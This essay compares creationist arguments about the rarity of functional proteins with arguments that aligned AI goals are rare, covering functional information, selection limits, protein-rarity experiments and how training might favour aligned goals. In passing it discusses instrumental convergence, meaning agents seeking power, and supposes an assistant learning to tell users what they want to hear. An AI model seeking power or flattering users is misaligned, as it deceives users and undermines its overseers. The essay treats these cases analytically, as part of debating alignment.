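Structure in the space of possible minds can also make AI more dangerous. Many writers who fear AI expect instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Gyges replies that these writers accept structure that suggests danger but don't look for structure that would help. This is a fair complaint about how they argue, but it doesn't show which kind of structure influences training more.

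Resembling a creationist argument doesn't make the AI argument wrong, and reasoning from rarity is often sound. A bank relies on it when it protects a card with a four-digit code. Only one code in 10,000 works, a thief gets a few tries, and a nearly correct code is no better than any other wrong one. The creationist argument fails because it is based on a false picture of how evolution works. To show that the AI argument fails in the same way, we have to look at what training keeps and discards.

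Gyges's essay argues against the belief that catastrophe is inevitable, but doesn't claim that AI is inherently safe. Commenters on Gyges's follow-up post, *against doom and pause ai*, objected that most people who worry about AI think catastrophe is likely, not inevitable. One compared the dispute to an argument about whether a large bridge can be built on the first attempt. It may well be possible, but teams racing each other with too little time and money may still get it wrong.

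## The view that rarity measures how much selection is needed

### Counts as starting odds

A count of possible goals doesn't predict what training will produce, but some people use it as a starting point. In the 2026 forum exchange, the participant who defended counting imagined every possible setting of a huge neural network's weights. Some settings would make the network a superintelligence, and a tiny fraction of those would make it a friendly one. The participant illustrated this with what they said were the first numbers that came to mind, starting with odds of friendliness of 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. Pre-training might then leave the odds anywhere between 1 in 10⁹⁹⁸ and ten to one in favour, which the participant summarized as a probability of about 20%. Post-training might move the odds much further in either direction, and the participant's final figure was perhaps 50%.

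Little of that 50% comes from the count. Nobody multiplied 10⁻⁹⁹⁹⁹ by a known factor to get 20%. The figure mostly reflects the participant's confidence that pre-training favours friendliness strongly enough, and someone who started from 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ could reasonably give the same answer. The count does show that a modest bias towards friendliness would not be enough. If training made a friendly outcome a billion times more likely, the odds would still be 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁰.

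Other defenders of counting weight each goal by its probability and still expect misaligned goals to dominate. In another forum discussion, a critic answered one of them with the example of a biased coin. If 1,000 flips give 600 heads, almost every guess about the coin's bias is wrong, yet one can be confident that the probability of heads is near 0.6, because the flips make values near 0.6 far more probable than the rest. Weights that describe networks before training are likewise only starting odds, which training can change. If the weights already include the effects of training, they do give the probability of each goal after training, but the defender then needs evidence about those effects.

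The middle position can be written as a formula. Let *f* be the share of goals that are aligned, and suppose the process is *r* times as likely to produce the average aligned goal as the average misaligned one. The odds of an aligned outcome are then *r* × *f*/(1 − *f*). When *f* is small, *r* must be about 1/*f* for the odds to be even.

### Functional information and bits of selection

Ratios this large are easier to handle as logarithms. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) uses a measure that the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003. The functional information of a target is −log₂ *f*, where *f* is its functional fraction. A function that half of all sequences perform has one bit, and one that only one in 1,024 performs has ten. A stricter standard of performance lowers *f* and so raises the functional information.

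The chapter's example is a ten-letter message to a fire department. There are 26¹⁰ strings of ten letters, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, and perhaps 1,000 of them, such as FIREONMAIN, would bring a fire engine to roughly the right place. That rarity comes to about 37 bits (the chapter gives 36). An experiment in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (Keefe and Szostak, 2001) suggests that about one random protein in 10¹¹ can bind ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, which also comes to about 37 bits. Creationists often cite a figure of 1 in 10⁷⁷, which corresponds to about 256 bits.

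Functional information describes a target, whereas bits of selection measure how much a process has raised the probability of an outcome. They are the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which selection has raised that probability above its value under uniform sampling. Making a 37-bit target certain takes 37 bits of selection, and giving it an even chance takes 36. If the forum participant's figures are taken at face value, pre-training supplies more than 33,000 bits, and post-training supplies 1.3 by raising the probability from 20% to 50%.

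If selection keeps the better half of a population in each round, a variant's share can at most double, even when all its carriers survive, so each round supplies at most one bit. Yudkowsky gives an example of stronger selection in his 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have sixteen children and only two survive to reproduce, selection keeps one child in eight and supplies at most three bits. It usually supplies less, because many deaths are bad luck.

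### Kimura's calculation

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated how fast selection accumulates information. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. A variant that spreads from a share *p* of a population to all of it therefore adds log₂(1/*p*) bits. A variant that starts in one organism in 10,000 adds about 13 bits.

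While selection is replacing inferior variants, a population reproduces less well than it could. If the better variant has share *x* and an advantage *s*, the population's average growth rate falls short of the best by *s*(1 − *x*). This shortfall is called the load. Meanwhile, *x* rises by about *sx*(1 − *x*) per generation, so the load is 1/*x* for each unit of increase in *x*. Added up from *p* to 1, the total load is ln(1/*p*), whatever the value of *s*. Stronger selection reaches the same total in fewer generations. J. B. S. Haldane had already found that the total doesn't depend on the strength of selection, and *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) credits Kimura with noticing that it equals the information gained, apart from the base of the logarithm. A load of *L* per generation therefore corresponds to a gain of *L*/ln 2, or about 1.44*L*, bits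 per generation.

Kimura took *L* to be 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He derived this value of *L*, rather than measuring it, from a hypothesis that evolution tends to minimise the total burden of selection and an assumed rate of one gene replacement every 300 generations (Kimura, 1960, *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*). He estimated a gain of about 10⁸ bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

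At 0.29 bits per generation, selection would supply 37 bits in about 130 generations and 256 bits, which corresponds to a rarity of 1 in 10⁷⁷, in about 890. Both are very short times in evolution, so if that rarity is a serious obstacle, it must be because selection has nothing to act on along the way. These figures also equate two different quantities, since Kimura's *p* is a variant's starting share of a population, while functional information depends on its share of all possible sequences.

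### How firm the speed limit is

Yudkowsky's essay put the limit for mammals at about one bit per generation for the whole gene pool. He also argued that copying errors would overwhelm selection in any genome with more than about 10⁸ meaningful bases, so the meaningful part of human DNA must fit into 25 megabytes. But his simulation did not match the argument, and he added a warning to the essay. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of meaningful DNA that selection could sustain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would allow the entire human genome to be meaningful.

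Sexual reproduction is one reason why a simple limit fails. Suppose that each of 10,000 sites in a genome has a good or a bad version with equal chance, and that every good version helps equally. The average organism has 5,000 good versions, and the better half of the population averages about 5,040. If mating then shuffles the survivors' versions thoroughly, each site in an offspring has a good version with probability 0.504. The chance that an offspring has all 10,000 good versions rises from 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 0.504¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a gain of about 115 bits in one round. Selection alone only doubled each surviving genome's share of the population, and the rest of the gain came from combining good versions that different survivors carried.

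The physicist David MacKay argued that a sexual population can gain roughly as many bits per generation as the square root of its genome size. Worden defends a limit near Kimura's in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). He concedes that his own "proof" isn't rigorous, but says MacKay's results apply to no living species because the assumption that the benefits of genes simply add up is too unrealistic.

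Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) give a more general treatment in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They compare the probability of each outcome with selection, *ψ*, to its probability without selection, *φ*, and define the information as the sum of *ψ* log₂(*ψ*/*φ*) over all outcomes. This is the average number of bits of selection behind the outcomes that occur. They proved that the information a population of *N* organisms gains per generation is at most *N* times the cost of selection, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. Kimura's rule allows only one bit per unit of cost.

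The difference arises because Kimura's calculation leaves out luck. Without selection, a new variant in one organism out of *N* still has a 1/*N* chance of taking over. Selection can guarantee that it does by letting only its carrier reproduce, but then each bit requires a full unit of selection. A slight advantage changes the odds with far less selection per bit. Much of strong selection only makes the variant spread faster, which adds no information if it would have won anyway. Hledík and colleagues calculate that, in principle, information equal to a tenth of the human genome's capacity could accumulate in a million generations. They think it unlikely that this happened, since some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

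### Weak selection repeated many times

If a variant leaves 1% more offspring than its rivals, each generation supplies only log₂ 1.01, or about 0.014, bits, but these add up over many generations. The table below gives the approximate number of rounds needed to bring a target from its share of sequence space to at least half of a population.

| Selection in each round | Most bits per round | Rounds for 1 in 10¹¹ | Rounds for 1 in 10⁷⁷ |
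|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best eighth survives | 3 | 13 | 86 |
| Only the better half survives | 1 | 37 | 256 |
| The target leaves 1% more offspring | 0.014 | 2,500 | 18,000 |
| The target leaves 0.01% more offspring | 0.00014 | 250,000 | 1.8 million |

Even the slowest case is quick compared with the history of life. But the table assumes that the target is already present in a population so large that luck doesn't matter. No population could contain a 1-in-10⁷⁷ sequence by chance, since even Dryden and colleagues' generous limit allows only 4 × 10⁴³ sequences in four billion years. Selection can therefore supply 256 bits only if it also favours things that fall short of the target.

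A simulation by Hledík and colleagues shows how much repeated selection can achieve despite chance and mutation. Each of its 40 organisms had 1,000 sites, and each site had either a good or a bad version. A good version raised fitness by 1%, an effect that chance often outweighs in so small a population. After a few thousand generations, the population reached a steady state in which selection had supplied only 0.088 bits per site, equivalent to having the good version about 67% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 sites, that added up to 88 bits. A typical organism had about 670 good versions, roughly eleven standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance.

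Weak selection was enough for an organism that needs 650 good versions, because it made that number normal when it had been practically impossible. An organism that needs all 1,000 remained practically impossible. If the sites are independent, the chance of a perfect genome rose from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to only about 2⁻⁵⁷⁰, a gain of 430 bits. More generations wouldn't help, because mutation and chance were undoing the gains as fast as selection made them.

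So weak selection can be enough if it consistently favors the same direction, acts on partial success, and builds up changes faster than other processes undo them. But a process that does not favor either of two variants supplies zero bits of selection between them, however many times it is repeated.

### The no free lunch theorems

Selection supplies bits only where the landscape has structure it can follow. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no free lunch theorems, which describe searches without such structure. If every possible assignment of scores to the points of a finite space is given equal weight, no method beats blind search on average, provided that neither tests the same point twice.

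An example with three sequences, A, B and C, shows why. Each either works or doesn't, so there are eight possible landscapes. A searcher tests A first, then tries its neighbour B if A works and the more distant C if A fails. B works in two of the four landscapes where A works, and C works in two of the four where A fails, so the second test succeeds in four of the eight, as often as a blind choice would. A searcher that moves away from every success does just as well. When all landscapes count equally, the score of one sequence gives no information about any other.

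Almost all the landscapes in this average are noise. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) describe a model of evolution in which every site in a genome affects every other, so one change scrambles the effects of all the rest. In this model, a population with five million sites per genome makes only about 17 improvements before every further change is harmful. By then, only about one site in 300,000 has changed.

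The example also shows that measuring selection from its results can mislead. At the end, selection protects every site, because changing any of them would lower fitness. Counting two bits for each protected site would give ten million bits, yet nearly the whole sequence is random and selection never changed it. Peck and Waxman conclude that counting protected sites is unreliable when genes interact.

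### Dembski and Marks on information put in beforehand

The intelligent-design writers William Dembski and Robert Marks built on these theorems around 2010. They compare the chance *p* that a blind search succeeds with the chance *q* that a better search succeeds, and call log₂(*q*/*p*) the better search's "active information". This is the same quantity as bits of selection. They claim that a search cannot create active information, so someone or something must have put it in beforehand.

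The earlier example of a search for one sequence of 100 amino acids supports this view. Each blind guess has a 1 in 20¹⁰⁰ chance of being right, which is equivalent to 432 bits, while a score that counts matching positions guides the search directly to the target. But only someone who already knew the target could have written that score.

Dembski and Marks then argue that finding a good search is at least as hard as finding the target. Suppose possible searches succeed with probability *p* on average. Then at most a fraction *p*/*q* of them can succeed with probability *q* or more, since otherwise the average would exceed *p*. Finding one that good by blind choice therefore takes at least log₂(*q*/*p*) bits, which equals the active information provided by a search that succeeds with probability *q*.

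This is correct, but it applies to a blind choice among searches. The uniform draw is now over search processes instead of sequences, and the argument from rarity requires the same extra premise as before. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström and the American geneticist Joe Felsenstein had made the central objection in 2007, in reply to Dembski's earlier use of the no free lunch theorems. On a landscape drawn at random, changing one base of an organism's DNA would be as damaging as replacing its whole genome, which is not how real mutations behave. In 2015, Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English extended the reply to Dembski and Marks, arguing that ordinary physics makes landscapes smoother because most things interact only weakly with most others.

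Gyges points to a mathematical version of the reply. If each landscape gets weight 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the length in bits of a computer program that can describe it, simple landscapes dominate the average, and the no free lunch theorems no longer hold.

Dembski and Marks can still ask why physics is so regular. That is a fair question about the universe, but it doesn't count against evolution, which requires regular physics, whatever the reason for it.

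### What each side must show about AI

Nobody disputes that AI developers put information into their systems when they choose the data, the network design and the rewards. The disagreement is about how much of this information favours aligned goals. Training on human text may supply an enormous number of bits, but many of them go towards grammar, facts and computer code, which a misaligned system could also use. The forum participant similarly argued that it would take a lot of very specific information to make friendly AI likely.

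*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* applies functional information to any system that generates many configurations and keeps some of them, including minerals and the atomic nuclei that form in stars. In principle, one could apply it to goals too. But *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* acknowledges that a rigorous calculation requires knowing every possible configuration and how well each one performs. Nobody has that information for goals, so neither side can say whether an aligned goal needs 40 bits or 40,000.

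Both sides can still study *r*, the degree to which training favours aligned goals over their rivals. People who expect training to fail have to show that *r* stays small compared with 1/*f*, for instance because many misaligned goals earn the same training score and are just as easy for a network to learn. Listing more possible goals doesn't show this. People who expect training to succeed have to name features of the data or the training method that separate aligned goals from close imitations, and give some reason to think the separation is large enough. Because a network learns from human text, its training isn't a uniform draw, but *r* could still be large or small.

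A weak preference might provide enough selection, because training repeats its adjustments so many times. Suppose an assistant could learn either honesty or the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A million examples in which both habits lead to the same answer, and which strengthen both equally, supply no bits favoring one over the other. If each of a thousand other examples raised the odds of honesty over flattery by 1%, together they would supply about 14 bits, enough to overcome starting odds of 20,000 to one against honesty. This assumes that the effects compound as they do in a breeding population, which would need separate evidence because gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of selecting among members of a population.

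## How rare functional proteins are

The figure of 1 in 10¹¹ for proteins that bind ATP and the creationists' figure of 1 in 10⁷⁷ both come from laboratory work, and other estimates lie even further apart. Nobody can test more than a tiny part of sequence space, so researchers estimate the fraction of sequences that work in two ways. In forward experiments, they make random sequences and look for any that work. In reverse experiments, they start with a natural protein, change parts of it at random, and count how many altered versions still work.

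### Screening random proteins

Keefe and Szostak made 6 × 10¹² proteins, each a chain of 80 random amino acids, and looked for any that bind ATP. They attached each protein to its own messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the instructions for building it. They then passed the mixture through a column containing ATP, kept the proteins that stuck to it, and used the attached RNA to make more of them for the next round. *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) reports that 6.2% of the pool bound to the column after eight rounds. The surviving proteins belonged to four families, which did not resemble one another or any known biological protein.

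Four successes in 6 × 10¹² is about 1 in 1.5 × 10¹². The procedure loses some working proteins in every round, so the true frequency should be higher, and Keefe and Szostak put it at about 1 in 10¹¹. Brem cautions that the early survivors seemed to use their attached RNA to hold the ATP, so 10¹¹ random proteins without RNA might not include one that works. After further rounds with added mutations, the best protein bound ATP tightly on its own, and it bound other nucleotides (the family of molecules ATP belongs to) at least a thousand times more weakly. Repeated selection had produced that protein from a weak start, so it shows how much a weak binder can be improved but doesn't show how common such proteins are.

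Random sequences pass easier tests much more often. Tretyachenko, Vymětal and colleagues used prediction software to look for helices and sheets, the regular local shapes in proteins, and found them almost as often in random chains as in natural ones (*Random protein sequences can form defined secondary structures*, 2017). They cite earlier experiments in which 5–20% of random sequences folded compactly. Perhaps no more than one sequence in 10,000 meets the stricter requirement of a stable, well-defined structure, according to Ferrada and Wagner (*Evolutionary Innovations and the Organization of Protein Functions in Genotype Space*, 2010).

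### Random sequences in living bacteria

A protein that binds ATP in a test tube may be useless to a cell. Neme, Amador and colleagues (2017), in *Random sequences are an abundant source of bioactive RNAs or peptides*, tested more directly whether random sequences are useful to cells. They put the sequences into the bacterium *E. coli* on plasmids (small rings of DNA) and let the bacteria compete. Up to 25% of the sequences they analysed seemed to help the cells grow. If that is right, useful sequences are billions of times more common than ATP binders.

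Critics doubted it for two reasons. A strain's share of a mixture can rise just because other strains do badly. The empty plasmid also makes a short protein of its own, and if that protein harms the cell, a random sequence could look helpful just by replacing it. Michael Knopp and Dan Andersson tested the second possibility. One of the most promising random sequences gave its host an advantage of 0.13 over the empty plasmid, but so did a plasmid without the promoter, the stretch of DNA that starts production. They concluded that there was no evidence of a benefit.

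Later work from the original laboratory has partly answered these objections. *The Effects of Sequence Length and Composition of Random Sequence Peptides* combined nine experiments and classed 16% of the sequences as consistently rising and 48% as neutral. In *Effects of the Expression of Random Sequence Clones on Growth*, Bhave and Tautz (2021) found that the apparently helpful sequences did not speed up growth during the exponential phase, but bacteria carrying them still beat bacteria carrying a neutral sequence in direct competition.

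Künzel, Borish and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test, in *A Reassessment of Positive Growth Effects of Expressed Random Sequence Clones*. They compared 64 of the original sequences with the plain plasmid and three modified versions of it. Each one's score was its growth advantage with production switched on minus its advantage with production switched off. The plain plasmid scored −0.05 and the version without a promoter scored 0.03, so the plasmid does do some harm. But the random sequence that had only matched the promoterless plasmid in Knopp and Andersson's test now scored 0.12. The ranking stayed much the same when the team left out the harmful sequences, so competition with failing strains doesn't explain the sequence's advantage either.

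Some of the benefits therefore look real, but the 25% is much less certain. Two sequences changed from helpful to harmful when Künzel and colleagues moved them into fresh cells, probably because the original cells or plasmids had mutated. The team chose its 64 sequences to cover the whole range from harmful to helpful, so the results can't show how common helpful sequences are. The review *De Novo Genes* acknowledges that the 25% may be too high. In human cells, 8% of random sequences became more common and 53% became less common, according to *Expression of Random Sequences and de novo Evolved Genes From the Mouse*.

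Frumkin, Vassallo and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries*, tested for a more specific function, protecting *E. coli* from a virus called T4. They screened two collections of about 100 million sequences each, with 50 random codons per sequence. In the first, where the mix of amino acids was close to nature's, 358 sequences gave protection, or about 1 in 280,000. In the second, which used only nine amino acids, mostly ones that repel water, 4,516 did, or about 1 in 22,000. Changing the pool of sequences raised the functional fraction almost thirteenfold.

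Four of the protective proteins were examined, and all four switched on a stress response that *E. coli* already has, which makes the cell secrete a protective coating. None attacked the virus. A random protein of 51 amino acids can defend a cell from a virus because the cell supplies nearly all the machinery.

### Axe's experiment on beta-lactamase

The figure of 1 in 10⁷⁷ comes from a reverse experiment that Douglas Axe published in 2004. He studied the larger domain (a section of 153 amino acids) of TEM-1 beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria by breaking down penicillin and related antibiotics.

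Axe expected many changes to the natural enzyme to have no visible effect, so he first made a weakened version. According to *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function*, a critique on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, this version differed from the natural domain at 22% of its positions and worked at 25 °C but not at 37 °C, the usual temperature for growing *E. coli*. He then chose four clusters of ten amino acids and replaced each cluster at random, while keeping the pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling positions. Bacteria with a working version survived a low dose of antibiotic.

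About 3 in 10,000 replacements worked in two of the clusters, and 1 in 100,000 worked in a third. None worked in the fourth, which put its rate below about 2 in 100,000. Taking the tenth root of a rate for ten positions gives the rate for one, so 3 in 10,000 becomes about 0.44. The average rate per position across the four clusters is 0.38. If all 153 positions are independent and equally tolerant, the share of sequences that work is 0.38¹⁵³, or about 10⁻⁶⁴.

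Raising a number to the power of 153 magnifies any error in it. Using only the two most tolerant clusters would have given an estimate of about 10⁻⁵⁴, and using only the cluster with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have given less than 10⁻⁷⁶.

The 10⁻⁶⁴ figure also covers only sequences that already have the right pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling positions. About one sequence in 10³³ has this domain's pattern, so the share of all sequences that form a working domain of this kind is 10⁻³³ × 10⁻⁶⁴, or 10⁻⁹⁷. Axe wanted to know the larger share that could do the same job with any fold. He estimated how common suitable patterns are for folds in general, and what share of folds would suit a particular function. Together these estimates multiply the 10⁻⁶⁴ by about 10⁻¹³, so he suggested that the true share might be as low as 10⁻⁷⁷.

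### Objections to the figure

The Panda's Thumb objects most strongly to the weakened enzyme, which was already so close to failing that changes the natural enzyme would tolerate were enough to stop it working. Axe chose it because a natural enzyme tolerates its first few changes unusually well, which would make working sequences look too common. But his method makes them look too rare. With an enzyme this close to failing, each new cluster has to be about as good as the one it replaces. In other working sequences, a good cluster in one place could make up for a poor one elsewhere, and Axe leaves these combinations out when he multiplies the separate success rates.

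The experiment also sampled only sequences similar to one enzyme. Bacteria have other beta-lactamases with unrelated structures, and more may be possible. Axe's last step estimates an allowance for other folds, but the right allowance is hard to know. Ferrada and Wagner looked at 1,343 enzyme functions and found that 86% had only one known structure, while DNA copying had 14. They expect the number of structures per function to rise as biologists describe more proteins.

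Intelligent-design writers then applied the figure more broadly. Stephen Meyer treated 1 in 10⁷⁷ as the chance of finding any functional protein of about 150 amino acids. William Dembski cited the work as evidence that functional proteins are beyond the reach of Darwinian evolution, in an expert report for the Dover trial, a US court case about teaching intelligent design. But Axe's estimate covers only one specified function. The share of sequences that do something useful must be larger, though nobody knows by how much.

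Similar experiments on other proteins have also given very different answers. Chorismate mutase is an enzyme of 93 amino acids that helps cells make amino acids. The Panda's Thumb gives its functional fraction as 1 in 10²⁴, and Ferrada and Wagner give it as 1 in 10²³. For the lambda repressor, a viral protein of 92 amino acids that switches genes off, the estimate is about 1 in 10⁶³. The two proteins are almost the same length, so length can't explain a gap of about 39 orders of magnitude.

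### Miller's calculation

In *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins*, published in *PLOS ONE*, Brian Miller (2025) tries to replace such case-by-case estimates with a general method. Miller works at the Biologic Institute, an organisation associated with intelligent design, where Axe has also worked.

For undemanding functions such as simple binding, Miller accepts direct counts from random sequences. He argues that demanding ones, such as reactions with several steps, are too rare to count and have to be calculated. For beta-lactamase, he uses a 2006 experiment by Shimon Bershtein and colleagues, who gave the enzyme random changes and counted the versions that still protected bacteria. He fits this curve to the share that works after *n* amino-acid changes:

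*P*(*n*) = exp(−0.104*n* − 0.019*n*²)

After 7 changes, 19% of versions still work, and after 14 only 0.6% do. The *n*² term is there because the changes do more harm together than they would separately.

Miller then assumes that all working sequences differ from the natural enzyme in at most 150 of its 263 amino acids, or 57%. About one in 10⁷⁴ of all sequences is this similar. He gives each change a one in three chance of leaving the enzyme working, because tolerance levelled off at about that value in the experiment. The chance that it still works after 150 changes is then (1/3)¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁷². Multiplying the two shares gives 10⁻¹⁴⁶ as the fraction of all sequences that work. If each change has a one in two chance instead, the result is 10⁻¹¹⁹.

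The curve is fitted to measurements of up to 14 changes, but the calculation extends it to 150. Miller regards his results as upper limits, because tolerance tends to keep falling as changes build up. The more serious problem is that he counts no working sequences outside the region. He draws its edge where he expects them to become too rare for a blind search to find in the history of life, at about 1 in 10⁴⁰. But the space outside is about 10⁷⁴ times as large as the region, so even a tiny share of working sequences there would dominate the total. If one in 10⁵⁰ of those distant sequences worked, a blind search would still never find one, but the overall share would be about 10⁻⁵⁰ instead of 10⁻¹⁴⁶.

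Miller addresses the related objection that unrelated proteins might do the same job, replying that nature often has ten or fewer unrelated protein families for a function. This would be good evidence that few such families are possible if evolution had explored all of sequence space. But Isakova, Streltsova and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Descent from a common ancestor restricts exploration of protein sequence space* that evolution has left vast areas of working sequences unexplored.

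The same paper by Miller also contains a simpler calculation based on stability, the energy that holds a protein in its folded shape. It counts a change as harmless if it reduces stability by less than a chosen amount. With a strict cut-off, 34% of changes to beta-lactamase are harmless and the share of working sequences is at most 10⁻¹²⁴. With a looser cut-off that Miller also considers reasonable for most proteins, 47% are harmless and the limit is 10⁻⁸⁷. These are all meant as upper limits, so they don't contradict one another, but they differ by up to 59 orders of magnitude for one enzyme, entirely because of their assumptions.

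Miller uses a borrowed formula for search times to argue only that a random search could not have found such proteins. He therefore thinks that researchers explaining their origin should look for nearby ancestral proteins and continuous paths of working sequences that natural selection could have followed. Maynard Smith had asked for the same thing in 1970.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Isakova and colleagues, citing an earlier paper by Miller, say published estimates range from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹²⁶. The upper end matches Keefe and Szostak's result, which came from sorting trillions of random proteins by what they do and which Miller rounds to 1 in 10¹². The lower end matches a figure that Pengfei Tian and Robert Best calculated in 2017 for OmpA, a protein in the outer membrane of bacteria. They used a computer model based on the protein's natural relatives and its stability to estimate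 how many sequences fold into a given structure. The upper end is therefore an estimate about function, while the lower end is about folding. Isakova and colleagues note that ATP binding is the only function with a comprehensive empirical estimate.

The table below puts some of these estimates in a common form. The fourth column shows how many of the 20 amino acids would have to be acceptable at each position to produce the estimated share, if all positions were independent and equally tolerant.

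| Protein or function | Length | Estimated share | Acceptable amino acids per position | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP binding | 80 | 10⁻¹¹ | 14.6 | Any random sequence that binds |
| Chorismate mutase | 93 | 10⁻²⁴ | 11.0 | Working versions of one enzyme |
| Lambda repressor | 92 | 10⁻⁶³ | 4.1 | Working versions of one protein |
| Beta-lactamase domain, any fold | 153 | 10⁻⁷⁷ | 6.3 | The same job done by any fold |
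| Beta-lactamase domain, same fold | 153 | 10⁻⁹⁷ | 4.6 | The same job done by one fold |
| Whole beta-lactamase | 263 | 10⁻¹⁴⁶ | 5.6 | Working sequences near one enzyme |
| OmpA | 171 | 10⁻¹²⁶ | 3.7 | Sequences that fold into one structure |

Put this way, the estimates are much closer. Those for ATP binding and OmpA differ by 115 orders of magnitude, but this is the difference between accepting about 15 of the 20 amino acids at each position and accepting about 4. Length accounts for little of the gap. If ATP binding needed 171 positions with the same tolerance at each, its share would be about 10⁻²³. The rest of the gap comes from OmpA's stricter requirement at each position, compounded over 171 positions.

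Even a tiny share of the possible sequences can be an enormous number. There are about 10²²² possible chains as long as OmpA, so a share of 10⁻¹²⁶ leaves about 10⁹⁶ that would fold like OmpA. The share doesn't show how many of these evolution could reach, because that also depends on where they are among the possible sequences.

The last column of the table draws the most useful distinction. Whether a cell could gain some protection from a virus depends on how many sequences protect it by any route, and Frumkin and colleagues found thousands. Close copies of TEM-1 are extremely rare, but their rarity only shows how hard it is to find a close copy. Evolution looks impossible when people use that kind of number to judge whether a cell could gain any protection at all.

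### What counts as an aligned goal

Claims that aligned goals are a tiny share of possible goals need the same details. The share depends on how closely a goal has to match what people want before it counts as aligned.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 yes-or-no features describe every goal and that all combinations count equally. The share of goals that are acceptable then depends on how closely they must match human values, even though the space of goals stays the same size. If only an exact match is acceptable, the share is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. If up to 100 features can be wrong, it is about 10⁻¹⁶¹, and if up to 400 can be wrong, it is about 1 in 7 billion. If only 20 features matter and all 20 must match, it is about one in a million.

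MIRI's fragility thesis, that a nearly right goal could still lose most of the value, would rule out generous definitions of an aligned goal. But some mistakes may matter much more than others. One wrong amino acid in an enzyme's active site can stop it from working, while dozens of substitutions elsewhere can leave it working well. If the same is true of goals, which parts are right would matter more than what percentage is right.

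MIRI's example of aliens who are less prone to boredom resembles a reverse experiment. MIRI starts from human values, changes one part and asks whether the result would still be good. If MIRI is right that the result would be terrible, human values can't change much in that direction and remain good. But the example leaves out goals that are quite unlike human values and still acceptable, much as Axe's experiment left out beta-lactamases unrelated to TEM-1. An AI might, for example, want only to carry out lawful requests and accept correction, without sharing any human tastes. People disagree about whether such a goal would stay safe in a very capable system, but if it would, it should be counted among the acceptable goals.

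The standard may also rise with the AI's power. In the beta-lactamase experiment that Miller used, tolerance for new changes fell faster when the bacteria faced a high dose of antibiotic than a low one, because an enzyme that works well enough against a low dose can fail against a high one. Similarly, a slightly wrong goal might do little harm in an assistant that drafts letters but a great deal in a system that runs a country's power grid. So an estimate of how rare aligned goals are has to specify how much power the AI would have.

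## When step-by-step search reaches a rare target

The time evolution needs to find a rare protein depends on where the search starts and what selection favours along the way. Theorists have calculated search times for idealised fitness landscapes, and biologists have measured small parts of real ones.

### Drifting across flat ground

*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) analyzes how the expected search time grows with the length *L* of a DNA sequence. Doubling the length makes the search eight times as long if the time grows polynomially as *L*³, but squares the time if it grows exponentially as 2 to the power *L*. With exponential growth, the search soon becomes infeasible as sequences get longer.

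In the basic model, a population reproduces asexually, and mutations are so rare that each one spreads through the whole population or dies out before the next appears. The target consists of a central sequence and every sequence that differs from it at no more than a fraction *c* of positions. With 100 bases and *c* = 0.1, the target contains about 10¹⁸ sequences. Every sequence outside it is equally fit, so selection gives no guidance and the population drifts at random.

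Suppose the sequence has 1,000 bases and 500 of them differ from the centre. Half of all mutations hit a position that differs, and one in three of these puts the right base there, so a mutation brings the sequence closer with probability 1/6. The other half hit a position that already matches and move the sequence further away, so steps away are three times as common as steps closer. The two are equally common only when 750 positions differ, which is the typical distance between two random sequences. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the search time is exponential if *c* is below 3/4 and polynomial otherwise.

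For 1,000 bases, they estimate an expected time of about 10⁶⁵ generations when *c* = 1/2 and about 2,700 when *c* = 3/4. Bacteria have had at most about 10¹⁴ generations since life began. Even 10²⁴ separate populations of a million cells, roughly all the bacteria on Earth, would have a chance below 10⁻²⁶ of finding the smaller target (*c* = 1/2) in 10¹⁴ generations.

The target's rarity largely explains the figure of 10⁶⁵. About one sequence in 10⁶⁴ matches a given sequence at half or more of its 1,000 positions, so uniform sampling would need about 10⁶⁴ draws to find one. Drifting in small steps does slightly worse. Without selection, a step-by-step search therefore has no advantage over uniform sampling, and the target's rarity is a good guide to the search time.

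### Slopes and repeated starts

Selection can reverse the balance between steps away and steps closer. Pavlogiannis (2014), in *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length*, gives a formula for a landscape where each correct base multiplies fitness by *r*. In a population of *N* organisms with *i* wrong positions, the ratio of steps away to steps closer is

3(*L* − *i*)/*i* × *r*^(−(*N* − 1))

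Without selection, *r* is 1 and the formula puts the balance at 750 wrong positions out of 1,000. If each correct base adds 1% to fitness, a population of 100 settles at about 530 wrong positions, because luck still cancels most of the advantage. In a population of 1,000, the same advantage outweighs luck so heavily that nearly every position matches the target.

The slope also has to extend to where the search begins. Chatterjee and colleagues considered *m* targets scattered at random, each with a slope that extends over a fraction *c* of the positions. For *c* below 3/4, the expected search time is very probably at least (1/*m*) × exp[2*L*(3/4 − *c*)²] generations, where *L* is the sequence length. With *L* = 1,000 bases and *c* = 1/2, this minimum is about 10⁵⁴ generations for one target. Even with 10⁴⁰ targets, it is about 10¹⁴.

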